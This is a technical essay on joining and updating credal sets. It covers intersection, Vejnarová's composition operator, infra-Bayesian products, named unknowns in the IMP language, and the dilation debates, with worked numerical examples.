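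When components disagree about the variables they share, an agent can still combine them by *intersection*, which keeps every joint distribution whose marginals lie in the components' credal sets. For components without shared variables, this is unknown interaction, which corresponds to the free product in infra-Bayesianism. *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) calls components *consistent* if their combination is free of contradiction, and *compatible* if marginalizing the combination also gives back each component unchanged.

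Suppose the river component puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.4, and the traffic component puts it between 0.5 and 0.7. No probability of rain satisfies both. An agent using both components would sell a ticket on rain at 0.4 and buy the same ticket at 0.5, losing 0.1 whether or not it rains.

If the traffic component instead gives rain a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the intersection is 0.3 to 0.4. The probability that the river is high is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability of rain, so its interval also shrinks, from 0.26–0.42 to 0.34–0.42, although the traffic component contains nothing about the river.

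Components can shrink even when they agree on every overlap. Suppose each variable in the loop of three pairs still has probability 1/2, but the two variables in each pair now differ with a probability between 0.6 and 1. At most two pairs can differ at once, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Any two of them add up to at least 1.2, so the third is at most 0.8, and each interval shrinks to 0.6–0.8. If the lower limits were 0.7, they would add up to 2.1, which is more than 2, so the intersection would be empty.

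*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) rejects combination by intersection, partly because the result does not always exist. An empty intersection at least shows the agent that something is wrong. A nonempty intersection that excludes the truth is a more serious problem because it gives no sign of the error. If the true probability of rain is 0.25, the river component is right and the traffic component is wrong, yet the intersection is 0.3 to 0.4. Intersection is safe only if every component's credal set contains the true distribution.

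The result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the components, and adding the same component twice changes nothing. If the running intersection property holds, the agent can find each component's new credal set without building the joint model. In a chain, it starts at one end and uses each component's credal set for the shared variables to remove members from the next component's credal set. It then does the same in the opposite direction. Miranda and Zaffalon prove a general version of this for trees of components. If the property doesn't hold, they group the variables into larger clusters that have it. The method can still take a lot of computation, because the descriptions of the sets passed between clusters may grow exponentially.

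### Vejnarová's operator of composition

Intersection can also produce more precision than the evidence seems to justify. If one component gives a shared event a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and another gives it 0.5 to 0.6, the intersection makes it exactly 0.5. Vejnarová (2013), in *Operator of Composition for Credal Sets*, uses an example with these ranges to show that keeping only matching distributions changes the original components. The *operator of composition* instead keeps one component intact and takes as much as possible from the other. Vejnarová later revised the definition in *Composition Operator for Credal Sets Reconsidered* (2017). To compose a component K about (X, Y) with a component L about (Y, Z), in that order:

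1. Take a member P of K and find its distribution for Y.
2. Find the members of L whose distribution for Y is nearest to that one. If K and L agree about Y, the nearest distribution is identical.
3. For each such member Q, form the joint distribution P(x, y)Q(z | y).
4. If P gives a positive probability to some value of Y that has probability zero under Q, keep every joint distribution with P as its marginal instead.
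5. Repeat for every member of K, and take the convex hull of the results.

The formula in step 3 makes X and Z independent given Y. Vejnarová proves that a joint credal set is the composition of its own marginals exactly when the variables found only in one marginal are independent of those found only in the other, given the variables they share. This is a conditional form of strong independence, and it reduces to strong independence when the marginals share no variables.

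In the rain example, if traffic is slow with probability 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry days, the methods give the following intervals.

| Model | Rain | River high | Traffic slow | River high and traffic slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River component | 0.20–0.40 | 0.26–0.42 | – | – |
| Traffic component | 0.30–0.70 | – | 0.38–0.62 | – |
| Intersection | 0.30–0.40 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.21–0.38 |
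| Composition, river first | 0.20–0.40 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.32–0.44 | 0.16–0.30 |
| Composition, traffic first | 0.30–0.70 | 0.34–0.66 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.23–0.51 |

Composition always preserves the first component. It preserves both components, and gives the same result in either order, exactly when they agree on the variables they share.

The assumption of conditional independence needs its own evidence. If high water closes a road, traffic will be slower when the river is high, even among wet days. Composition will then underestimate how often a high river and slow traffic occur together. Intersection allows for any such link, as long as both components are correct.

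If two components differed at all on the overlap, the 2013 definition combined every member of one with every member of the other, except where zero probabilities prevented this. Suppose the traffic component contains all mixtures of two distributions. In one, rain has probability 0.2 and traffic is always slow, and in the other, rain has probability 0.5 and traffic is never slow. If the river component also allows any probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5, then "wet and slow" has probability at most 0.2. If the river component's upper limit for rain were 0.499 instead, the 2013 definition would raise that bound to 0.499. The revised definition removes this jump by combining only the nearest members.

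But because composition uses the nearest members, learning more about a component can replace an answer instead of narrowing it. If the river component gives rain a probability of exactly 0.2, composing it with this traffic component makes slow traffic certain. If the agent then learns that the distribution with rain at 0.5 is the right one for traffic, that distribution becomes the nearest, and slow traffic becomes impossible. Composition therefore fails the sharpening test, which intersection passes.

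Step 4 can also discard useful knowledge. Suppose a traffic component is built only from wet-day data, so it gives dry days probability zero. Composing the river component with it leaves the probability of slow traffic completely unknown, even on wet days, for which the traffic component gives an exact probability.

The calculations are also harder than the rain example suggests. *Composition of Credal Sets via Polyhedral Geometry* (Vejnarová and Kratochvíl, 2017) composes two components with four extreme points each. Composing them in one order gives a result with 23 extreme points, and the other order gives 16. The paper's algorithm relies on a conjecture that it is enough to combine the extreme points of the two sets and of their matching parts.

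### Grouping, and links inside a component

The way compositions are grouped can change the result even if every two components agree. In Vejnarová's *Credal Compositional Models and Credal Networks*, one component gives X a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and another gives Y a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A third component, for the pair, agrees with both but gives X without Y probability zero. Composing the two single-variable components first makes X and Y independent, so X without Y has probability 0.08 to 0.35. Adding the pair component afterwards changes nothing, because composition preserves the model that comes first. If the agent instead composes Y with the pair and then X with the result, X without Y has probability zero.

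Starting with the pair component avoids the problem. The order (X, Y), X, Y has the running intersection property, while X, Y, (X, Y) does not. Vejnarová proves that if an order has this property and every two components agree, composing the components in that order reproduces each of them.

Composition can also preserve links between local probabilities that an ordinary credal network loses, because it stores each component whole. In another of Vejnarová's examples, a component for two variables, X and Y, gives X a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. If a modeller splits the component into a credal set for Y and separate sets for X given each value of Y, the strong extension widens that range to between 0.28 and 0.80. The range widens because the network allows every combination of these local probabilities, while the original component contained only some of them.

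### Components that are only conditional

Some components give the probabilities of one variable only conditional on another. Miranda and Zaffalon consider a component for X given Y and another for Y given Z, with every conditional probability equal to 1/2. The largest joint set for (X, Y) allows any probability for Y, while the largest set for (Y, Z) fixes it at 1/2. This difference is not a conflict, because the component for X given Y does not restrict the probability of Y.

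Conditional components can conflict only if more than one describes the same variable, or if the arrows from conditions to outcomes form a cycle. Neither can happen in a credal network. The traffic team could therefore avoid the disagreement about rain by supplying only the probabilities of slow traffic on wet and dry days. In this example, that gives the same joint model as composition with the river component first.

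### Choosing how to join the components

1. *Test the overlap.* For every two components that share variables, calculate each one's credal set for those variables and compare the complete sets, since matching intervals may hide a difference. Skip any variable that a component uses only as a condition.

2. *Test the structure.* Remove any component whose variables in common with the others all belong to one other component, and repeat. If this leaves a single component, adding the others back in reverse order satisfies the running intersection property. If the process gets stuck earlier, no order does.

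3. *If both tests succeed, choose by the evidence about dependence.* Compose the components if there is reason to think that the remaining variables are independent given the shared ones. Otherwise, intersect them. Both methods reproduce every component.

4. *If only the structure fails, intersect the components in each loop and compare the result with the originals.* An empty result means that at least one component is wrong. Data on separate pairs may not reveal which one, so the agent should re-learn the loop from records that contain all its variables at once.

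5. *If the overlaps differ, find out why.* Intersect the components if all of them describe the same population and there is good reason to trust each one. If one component has a poor estimate of the shared variables but reliable conditional probabilities, compose it with the better component first. For example, a traffic survey may have covered an unusually wet month. If the intersection is empty, or nobody can explain the difference, re-learn the components from data in which the shared variables have the same meaning and come from the same population.

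## When the order or the reuse of components changes the answer

When two components overlap, the order of composition can change the result, because the first component overrides the second wherever they conflict. Order can matter even when the components share no variables and so cannot conflict.

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but knows nothing about a bit, which is either 0 or 1. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. If someone writes down the bit and seals it in an envelope before the toss, the coin matches it with probability exactly 0.5, because the coin has an even chance of landing on whichever value was written. If someone instead writes the bit after seeing the toss, the probability of a match can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because that person may copy the coin, write the opposite, or do anything in between.

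In both stories, the coin's credal set contains only the fair distribution, and the bit's contains every distribution on 0 and 1. But an agent that believes the envelope story would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on a match, while one that believes the other story would pay nothing. The two answers come from nesting the same two expectations in opposite orders. Reversing the order for the two urns also changed the answer, but it moved each bound by only 0.01.

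The relevant order here is that of information, not time. If someone writes the bit after the toss but cannot learn how the coin landed, the probability of a match is still 0.5. A modeller who lists components in chronological order can therefore unintentionally let one depend on another.

### The products of infra-Bayesianism

The same problem appears in infra-Bayesianism, whose belief states are more general than credal sets. An *infradistribution* is a rule h that gives a value h(f) to every bounded continuous payoff function f. Raising a payoff never lowers its value, and the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. A mixture of two payoffs has a value at least as high as the same mixture of their values. Two technical conditions limit how fast h changes and how much it depends on remote outcomes.

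An infradistribution is also equivalent to a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure whose total need not be 1 and b is a guaranteed payoff of zero or more. The value h(f) is the smallest value of ∫f dm + b over the pairs in the set. The extra generality is meant for updating. An infradistribution is *crisp* if h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. In that case, every pair that affects its values has a probability distribution as m and b = 0, so the infradistribution is a closed convex credal set and h is its lower expectation.

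The *direct product* of two infradistributions nests one inside the other:

(h₁ × h₂)(f) = h₁(x ↦ h₂(y ↦ f(x, y))).

Let c(f) = ½f(0) + ½f(1) represent the coin and u(f) = min(f(0), f(1)) the unknown bit. Let f equal 1 if the coin and the bit match, and 0 otherwise.

| Product | Inner step | Outer step | Lower probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| u × c (bit first) | For either bit, the coin matches with probability ½ | Smaller of ½ and ½ | ½ |
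| c × u (coin first) | For either side of the coin, the worst bit never matches | Average of 0 and 0 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian literature explains this with an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who always picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. In h₁ × h₂, Murphy sees x before picking a distribution for y. Murphy's options do not depend on x, but the choice among them may. The direct product is not commutative, as the coin and the bit show, but it is associative, because either way of grouping three components nests their expectations in the same order.

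The *free product* is associative and commutative. For crisp infradistributions, it restricts only the marginals, so it keeps every correlation they allow, which is known as unknown interaction. For the coin and the bit, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever comes first in the product.

For crisp infradistributions, the direct product is the irrelevant natural extension from the earlier sections, with the first component irrelevant to the second. Its formula is the same nested calculation that gives the extension's lower expectations, and two closed convex sets with the same lower expectations are the same set.

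Both products also have the original credal sets as their marginals. Miranda and Zaffalon call a joint model *conforming* if it reproduces the parts it came from, and they connect this property with irrelevance, epistemic independence and the strong product. Of the six tests for joining parts, the direct product fails the order test and passes the separate-evidence test in only one direction. The free product passes the order test but fails the separate-evidence test completely, because learning the value of one variable can dilate the interval for the other.

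Later infra-Bayesian work adds an *independent product*, which restricts the conditional distributions in both directions. For credal sets, this is the independent natural extension, not the strongly independent set. The two sets are the same for the coin and the bit, where the probability of a match is exactly 0.5, but the independent product gives a wider interval for the two urns. So none of the three products corresponds to strong independence.

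The independent product is less like ordinary multiplication than two theorems about it suggest. One of them equates the lower expectation of f(X)g(Y) with the product of the lower expectations of f(X) and g(Y). This is correct if neither function is ever negative, but not in general. For the urns that score +1 for red and −1 for white, the lower expectations of the two scores are 0 and −0.4, so their product is 0, but the lower expectation of the product of the scores is about −0.36.

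The other theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. The entropy of a credal set is the largest entropy of any member. The entropy of an independent product is the sum of the entropies of its parts, and the same is true of the free product. This is because no joint distribution has more entropy than its two marginals combined, and the ordinary product of the two highest-entropy members has exactly the sum of their entropies. So the fact that entropies add doesn't show how much correlation a product allows.

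### Two programs that should not be equal

These products join complete components side by side. In many world models, the outcome of one step also determines which step comes next. Liell-Cock and Staton treat such models as programs that mix fair coin tosses with *Knightian choices*, which are draws of a bit with unknown probabilities. Their main example compares two programs that each output red, green or blue.

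- *The one-bit program* draws an unknown bit and then tosses a fair coin. If the bit is 1, it outputs red. If the bit is 0, it outputs green on heads and blue on tails.
- *The two-bit program* tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws an unknown bit and outputs red for 1 and green for 0. On tails, it draws another unknown bit and outputs red for 1 and blue for 0.

In the one-bit program, if the bit is 1 with probability p, then red has probability p, and green and blue have probability (1 − p)/2 each. In the two-bit program, the probability that the bit is 1 can differ between heads and tails. If the bit is certain to be 0 after heads and 1 after tails, the output is green half the time, red half the time and never blue. A gamble that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue has an expected value of exactly 0 in the one-bit program, but its value can be anywhere from −5 to 5 in the two-bit program.

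Liell-Cock and Staton want a language for such models to meet two requirements. One is that only the flow of data between steps should matter. Two steps that don't use each other's results can then change places, and a step whose result is never used can be dropped. The other is that branching should work as it does in any programming language, so an instruction that comes just before a branch can move into both sides of it. Both seem harmless, and ordinary probabilistic programs meet them. But together they turn the one-bit program into the two-bit program:

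1. Draw a bit, toss the coin, and branch on the coin. This is the one-bit program.
2. Toss the coin, draw a bit, and branch on the coin. The draw and the toss have changed places, since neither uses the other's result.
3. Toss the coin, branch on it, and draw a bit in each branch. The draw has moved into both sides of the branch.

Line 3 is the two-bit program. If the language has only one instruction for drawing an unknown bit, any semantics for it must therefore assign these two programs the same meaning, although their credal sets differ.

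The standard treatment of credal sets in programming-language theory avoids this by rejecting the step from line 1 to line 2. It uses a *monad*, a general rule for feeding the result of one uncertain step into the next. The rule for convex sets takes a distribution for the earlier step and, for each possible result of that step, any member of the next step's credal set. The member may differ from one result to another. In line 1, the bit comes before the coin and cannot depend on it, so green and blue stay equally likely. In line 2, the bit's distribution may depend on the coin, so the result is already the larger credal set of the two-bit program.

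A monad is *commutative* if unrelated steps can be swapped without changing the result. The convex-sets monad is not commutative because it nests its expectations, which is also why order matters in the direct product.

Strong independence does not solve the problem by itself, even though it is symmetric. If the language treats every pair of unrelated steps as strongly independent, the coin and the bit factorise in either order, so lines 1 and 2 agree. But in line 3, one branch has a credal set for red and green, and the other has a credal set for red and blue. Neither set records that both came from the same bit. Combining them therefore gives the two-bit program, so the failure now occurs between lines 2 and 3.

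Lynch describes the general difficulty using *Markov categories*, abstract settings for probability in which the data-flow rules hold. None of the usual ways to form a joint credal set satisfies all the conditions for a Markov category. The two programs suggest that another product of sets would not help, because a credal set records which distributions are possible but not which unknowns they depend on.

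### Naming each unknown

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown a name. An unknown that appears under the same name in two branches has the same value in both, while unknowns with different names can vary separately. Moving "draw a" into both sides of a branch still leaves the program with one unknown, because both copies use the name a. The two-bit program draws a after heads and b after tails, so it has two unknowns. Both requirements now hold without making the programs equal.

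A model with k named unknowns is a table with one row for each of their 2ᵏ settings, and each row contains an ordinary probability distribution. The one-bit program has two rows:

| a | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two-bit program has four:

| a | b | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
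| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each program's credal set is the convex hull of its rows. In the triangle of all distributions over the three colours, the one-bit program's credal set is a line segment and the two-bit program's is a quadrilateral.

To join two components with different names, one takes every combination of their settings and joins the two distributions for each combination by ordinary probability. Ordinary probability is commutative, so order makes no difference within any row, and therefore none to the whole table. One takes the convex hull only after joining all the components. This structure is a *graded monad*, a monad that attaches a label to each step. Here the label is the set of names the step uses.

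For the coin and the unknown bit, the table has two rows, and the probability of a match is 0.5 in both, whichever comes first. A modeller who believes that someone watches the toss before writing the bit has to express this by using one name for the bit after heads and another for the bit after tails, because the order of the lines no longer creates dependence. The table then has four rows, and the probability of a match ranges from 0 to 1.

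Liell-Cock and Staton prove that named unknowns give bounds at least as tight as those from the convex-sets monad. With named unknowns, each row of a joint table uses one setting of the later component for all results of the earlier one. The convex-sets monad also allows the setting to change from one result to another.

A robot example from Liell-Cock and Staton's later paper illustrates the difference. The robot starts at the first of three points and tries twice to move forward one point, with a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9 each time. If each attempt has its own named unknown, the robot ends at the middle point with probability between 0.18 and 0.48. Under the convex-sets monad, the second chance may depend on whether the first attempt succeeded, and the range widens to between 0.15 and 0.60. The robot reaches the upper value when the first chance is 0.6 and the second is 0.6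 after a success and 0.9 after a failure, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

The tighter interval is better only if its assumption is true. If the ground is slippery at the middle point, the second chance depends on the first result, and the true probability may lie outside 0.18 to 0.48. The theorem compares two readings of the same program, but the modeller must decide which one describes the world.

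### Whether fewer distinctions would do

Names distinguish many models that have the same credal set. For example, an unknown bit a and its opposite both have the credal set of all distributions on 0 and 1, but treating them as equal would equate two programs that have different credal sets. The first program tosses a fair coin and outputs a whichever way the coin lands, so the probability that it outputs 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The second program outputs a on heads and the opposite of a on tails. It outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, because for either value of a, exactly one side of the coin leads to 1.

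Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their model is *maximal* in this sense. No further equations between models can be added without losing compositionality or merging different credal sets. A variant of the coin example shows why. Suppose two different tables use the same names, and each is made into a program that flips a coin, runs its table on heads, and outputs the settings of the unknowns on tails. The tables differ in at least one row, and the tails output identifies that row, so the two programs have different credal sets.

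An agent that will go on combining its components therefore has to store the whole table. It can take the convex hull when it needs an answer, but if it stores only the hull, it can no longer tell which later combinations would be correct. Moral and Cano's argument raised a similar problem for an agent that stores only its joint model and then learns something new about one part. Lynch also finds the names natural in practice, since someone who reasons carefully about a belief should write down everything unknown in it.

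### The cost of the names

Liell-Cock and Staton turned the theory into a small programming language called IMP, in which the type of each program lists the names of its unknowns. A program that uses a name twice on the same path does not compile, because the modeller might want either to read the same draw again or to make a new draw with the same unknown chance. The instruction *tag* renames all the unknowns in a component so that a program can reuse the component with fresh ones. IMP does not rename them automatically, since that could give separate names to an unknown that the modeller meant two branches to share.

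The list of names shows which unknowns might affect the result, but some of them may have no effect. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door that hides a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and the host's preference between them is unknown. IMP lists this preference as an unknown, but a contestant who switches doors wins with probability exactly 2/3 whatever the host prefers.

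Computation is the larger problem. A robot with two unknowns per move has 16 settings after two moves, although only six of them are extreme points of its credal set. After ten moves it has more than a million settings. Calculating exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

IMP also has two faster methods. One replaces every unknown probability with an interval and does the whole calculation once. Its bounds always contain the correct ones, but it does not keep track of whether the same unknown appears in two places, which is what the names are for. For the gamble on green against blue in the one-bit program, the correct answer is exactly 0, but this method gives −5 to 5, which is the answer for the two-bit program.

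The other fast method starts with each unknown at 0.5 and adjusts all of them step by step towards the worst or best case. It keeps track of shared unknowns, but it can stop at a local worst case that isn't the overall worst. Liell-Cock and Staton tested it on versions of Ellsberg's urn with more colours, and it stayed accurate up to nine colours, or seven unknown bits.

*noDice* (2026), a language by Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Kaminski, does not name its unknown choices. It compiles a program into a compact decision process and calculates the maximum probability of each output. Its decision processes are much smaller than those of other approaches, and on some benchmarks it is faster than the best existing tools. But Liell-Cock and Staton point out that without names, reordering unrelated steps can change the answer. Similarly, in credal trees, letting an unknown depend on earlier results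 made exact calculation easier but the bounds wider. *noDice* is therefore a better fit for an environment with an opponent who sees what has happened so far than for separate parts with fixed but unknown chances.

Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, show programs as boxes joined by wires, with an extra wire for each unknown bit instead of a name. A box with k such wires represents 2ᵏ ordinary probability tables. Two diagrams have the same meaning exactly when the paper's rewriting rules can turn one into the other. The only rule added to those for ordinary probability is that drawing an unknown bit and then discarding it is the same as not drawing it. Steps that do not depend on each other can change places in this version too.

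The rules allow reordering the unknown wires or adding unused ones, but not joining two into one. Joining them would add information, because it would turn separate unknowns into a shared one and remove half the tables. Whoever builds the component has to include shared unknowns from the start.

### Using the same component twice

Suppose a model uses the same component twice, and the component succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of one success and one failure depends on how the two uses are related.

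| How the two uses are related | Probability that the outcomes differ |
|---|---|
| Both read one stored outcome | 0 |
| Both have a chance of 0.4, or both have a chance of 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Both have the same unknown chance, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Each has its own unknown chance, and the trials are independent | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| The second chance may depend on the first outcome | 0.40 to 0.60 |
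| Nothing is known about the connection | 0 to 1 |

If both uses of the component have the same chance p, the outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 when p is 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.50 when p is 0.5. If the chances are p and q, the probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which reaches 0.52 when one is 0.4 and the other is 0.6. If the second chance may depend on the first outcome, the probability that the outcomes differ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, because the second trial can give the opposite result with any probability in that range after either outcome.

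Requiring each outcome to be irrelevant to the other does not narrow that last interval. A distribution that gives probability 0.2 to two successes, 0.2 to two failures and 0.3 to each mixed result satisfies both conditions, and the outcomes differ with probability 0.6. For this component, the maximum probability that the outcomes differ is the same under epistemic independence as when the second chance depends on the first outcome.

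The rows for a shared chance differ because IMP represents an interval as an unknown switch between its two ends. If the model reads the switch once and uses that setting for both trials, the probability is exactly 0.48, and the convex hull adds nothing because both rows of the table contain the same number. This misses the value of 0.50 at p = 0.5. As noted earlier, repetition independence is an exception where the extreme points alone do not give the right bounds. A modeller who wants the full interval for this question can let the unknown choose between 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

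If the two uses have separate chances, the modeller names them differently. If the second chance can depend on the first outcome, the modeller needs three unknowns: one for the first use, one for the second use after a success, and one for the second use after a failure. Unknown interaction cannot be built this way from the two components, because every row of the table still combines the two uses by ordinary probability. The modeller would have to write the joint credal set for both outcomes as a single new component.

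The choice depends on what the component describes. Two trials of one stable machine share an unknown chance, while two machines of the same design may have different ones. If a failure can overheat the machine or warn an opponent, it may change the chance on the second trial. Using one name for two different machines is risky. If their chances are 0.4 and 0.6, the outcomes differ with probability 0.52, which is outside the interval for a shared chance. Using separate names for one machine is less precise but safe, because separate names also allow equal chances.

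The probability that both uses succeed ranges from 0.16 to 0.36 whether the uses share one chance of success, whether they have separate chances, or whether the second use's chance depends on the first outcome. Checking how often both succeed would therefore not reveal a wrong choice among these assumptions.

Over many steps the differences can become much larger. *infra bayesian logic* describes a language for building an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses from smaller parts. The full language still lacks a working semantics, partly because the intersection of two belief states does not always vary continuously with those states, but a simpler version works for finite sets. In one of the paper's examples, a system is supposed to switch between two states, A and B, at every step, but each time it may fail to switch, with an unknown probability of up to 1/3. If it starts in A and never fails,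 it is back in A after every even number of steps.

The language builds predictions by nesting one step inside the next, so the failure rate may depend on the current state and the step. In the worst case, the system fails a third of the time when on schedule and never when off schedule, so it cannot get back on schedule. The lower probability that it is in A is then (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, after four steps and about 0.02 after ten.

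If the failure rate is instead a fixed unknown that is the same in both states, the lower probability is about 0.51 after four steps and stays above 0.5 after any even number of steps. The bounds are the same if each step has its own unknown rate, as long as the rate does not depend on the state. A switch could reach the nested bounds only if its failure rate depended on its state and that dependence reversed at every step. An opponent who wants the agent's prediction to fail could arrange this, but an ordinary mechanical fault is unlikely to produce it.

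## Updating the joint model on new evidence

The usual way to update a credal set is to condition each of its distributions on the evidence. This is the simplest of several rules, and Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, hold that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise model. Conditioning each distribution can make an agent's probabilities less precise whatever the agent observes. A question *dilates* an event if every possible answer lowers the event's lower probability and raises its upper probability. Dilation occurs in each of the cases below.

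| Joint model | What the agent learns | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 irrelevant to urn 2 | The colour from urn 2 | Red from urn 1 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.30–0.903 |
| Unknown interaction | The colour from urn 1 | Red from urn 2 | 0.3–0.7 | 0–1 |
| Fair coin strongly independent of an unknown bit | Whether they match | Heads | 0.5 | 0–1 |

The first row shows the limits calculated earlier for the three-urn story when the second ball is red. A white second ball gives the same limits because the agent's range for the second draw is symmetric around one half.

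Under unknown interaction, one distribution in the joint set gives probability 0.5 to two reds and 0.5 to two whites. Another gives 0.5 to each mixed pair. In both distributions, each ball is red with probability 0.5, which the marginal sets allow. If the ball from urn 1 is red, a red ball from urn 2 is certain under the first distribution and impossible under the second.

In the third row, heads again counts as 1, and the bit is 1 with an unknown probability β, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The coin and the bit match with probability 0.5 and are both 1 with probability β/2, so the probability of heads is β given a match and 1 − β given a mismatch. Learning the bit itself would have left the probability of heads at 0.5.

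So under strong independence, evidence about one part alone doesn't change the probabilities for the other, but evidence about how the two are related can. If the draws from the two urns are strongly independent and the agent learns only whether the balls match, its interval for the probability of red from urn 1 widens from 0.5–0.8 to 0.30–0.903, whether or not they match.

This limits when an agent can update its parts separately. If the evidence is a reading of each ball, and the errors in the two readings are unrelated, the agent can update K₁ and K₂ separately and then join them again, because Bayes' rule turns each product P₁ × P₂ into the product of the two updated distributions. If the evidence is that the balls match, the agent has to store a joint set for the pair afterwards, since a red ball from one urn now implies a red ball from the other.

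### Dilation as a sign of possible dependence

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2014) gives new proofs of that study's main results. Let E be an event and H any possible answer to a question.

- *Necessary:* if the question dilates E, then E and H are negatively correlated under every distribution that gives E its lowest probability given H, and positively correlated under every distribution that gives E its highest. If the credal set is closed and convex, E and H are also independent under at least one member.
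- *Sufficient:* the question dilates E if, for every answer H, E and H are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives E its lowest prior probability, and positively correlated under some distribution that gives E its highest.

An event with an exact probability is especially easy to dilate, because every distribution in the credal set gives it the same prior probability. The event only has to be positively correlated with the evidence under some of these distributions and negatively correlated under others. For the coin, heads and a match would occur together with probability 0.25 if they were independent. The probability is 0.05 if β is 0.1, a negative correlation, and 0.45 if β is 0.9, a positive one.

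The necessary condition implies that a question cannot dilate E if E is independent of every answer under every distribution in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore treat dilation as a warning that the model allows a dependence whose direction the agent doesn't know. They call dilation *improper* if the model leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related. For example, if an agent knows that two strangers drew the balls separately but still uses unknown interaction, the resulting dilation is improper, and the agent can remove it by switching to strong independence.

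They also proposed a condition that was meant to be both necessary and sufficient. It requires a negative correlation under all distributions close to the lowest conditional probability, and a positive one under all those close to the highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that it fails. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, discuss one of their examples, in which the credal set contains all mixtures of two distributions:

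| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 3/24 | 12/24 | 8/24 | 1/24 |
| Second distribution | 5/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 17/24 |

Learning whether A happened dilates B, but learning whether B happened does not dilate A:

| Event | Before | If the other event happened | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.250–0.458 | 0.200–0.833 | 0.056–0.889 |
| A | 0.250–0.625 | 0.273–0.833 | 0.056–0.923 |

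Under the first distribution, learning B lowers the probability of A from 0.625 to 0.273, a strong negative correlation. But 0.273 is above 0.25, the lowest prior probability of A in the set. Correlation is symmetric and compares two probabilities under one distribution, while dilation depends on limits over the whole set, so B can dilate A without A dilating B. The repaired theorem replaces each distribution's own prior probability for A with the limit over the set. It is now correct but close to a restatement of the definition, so Seidenfeld and Wasserman's conditions are more informative about when to expect dilation.

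### The dispute over the coin and the bit

The philosopher Roger White considers the coin and the bit a decisive counterexample to imprecise beliefs. The agent knows nothing about the bit, so hearing "they match" seems to teach it nothing about the coin, and its probability for heads should stay at 0.5. Another philosopher, James Joyce, accepts the dilation and considers the report highly relevant to the coin, even for an agent that knows nothing about the bit.

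Pedersen and Wheeler take a position between the two. They agree with Joyce that the report and the coin are dependent, but think the agent can still treat the report as irrelevant to the coin. They propose this mainly to show that imprecise models can accommodate both intuitions.

It is hard to see how a joint credal set could do so. Let m be the probability of a match, and suppose heads has probability 0.5 after either report. The bit is 1 if the coin lands heads and they match, or if it lands tails and they don't, so it is 1 with probability 0.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5. The report can therefore be irrelevant to the coin only if the bit is exactly fair, but the agent was supposed to know nothing about the bit, so Joyce is right on the story as told.

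Pedersen and Wheeler also offer a betting argument, but it supports randomising rather than keeping the probability at 0.5. After each match, the agent guesses how the coin landed and wins or loses one euro. If it guesses by tossing another fair coin, its expected gain is zero for every value of β, so the report seems to make no practical difference. But an agent whose interval has widened to 0–1 can guess the same way, with the same expected gain of zero under every distribution. An agent that kept its probability at 0.5 would have no reason to avoid guessing heads every time, which loses 80 cents per match on average if β is 0.1.

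### Paying to avoid information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that an agent with a single distribution never expects to do worse by waiting for free information before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 on heads, and the agent follows the worst-case rule, choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. Before any report, buying is worth 10 cents. After either report, the probability of heads could be 0, so buying has a lower expectation of −40 cents and the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 10 cents not to hear the report.

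Seidenfeld replies by rejecting the worst-case rule and keeping dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler (2015), in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, argue that whether Good's principle should hold depends on the agent's model and its decision rule. Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this means giving up Bayesian conditioning as a general rule. Collecting more data does not reliably remove dilation, which can persist in the limit. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, found such persistence in certain robust Bayesian models, which use sets of distributions to test how much a conclusion depends on the assumptions.

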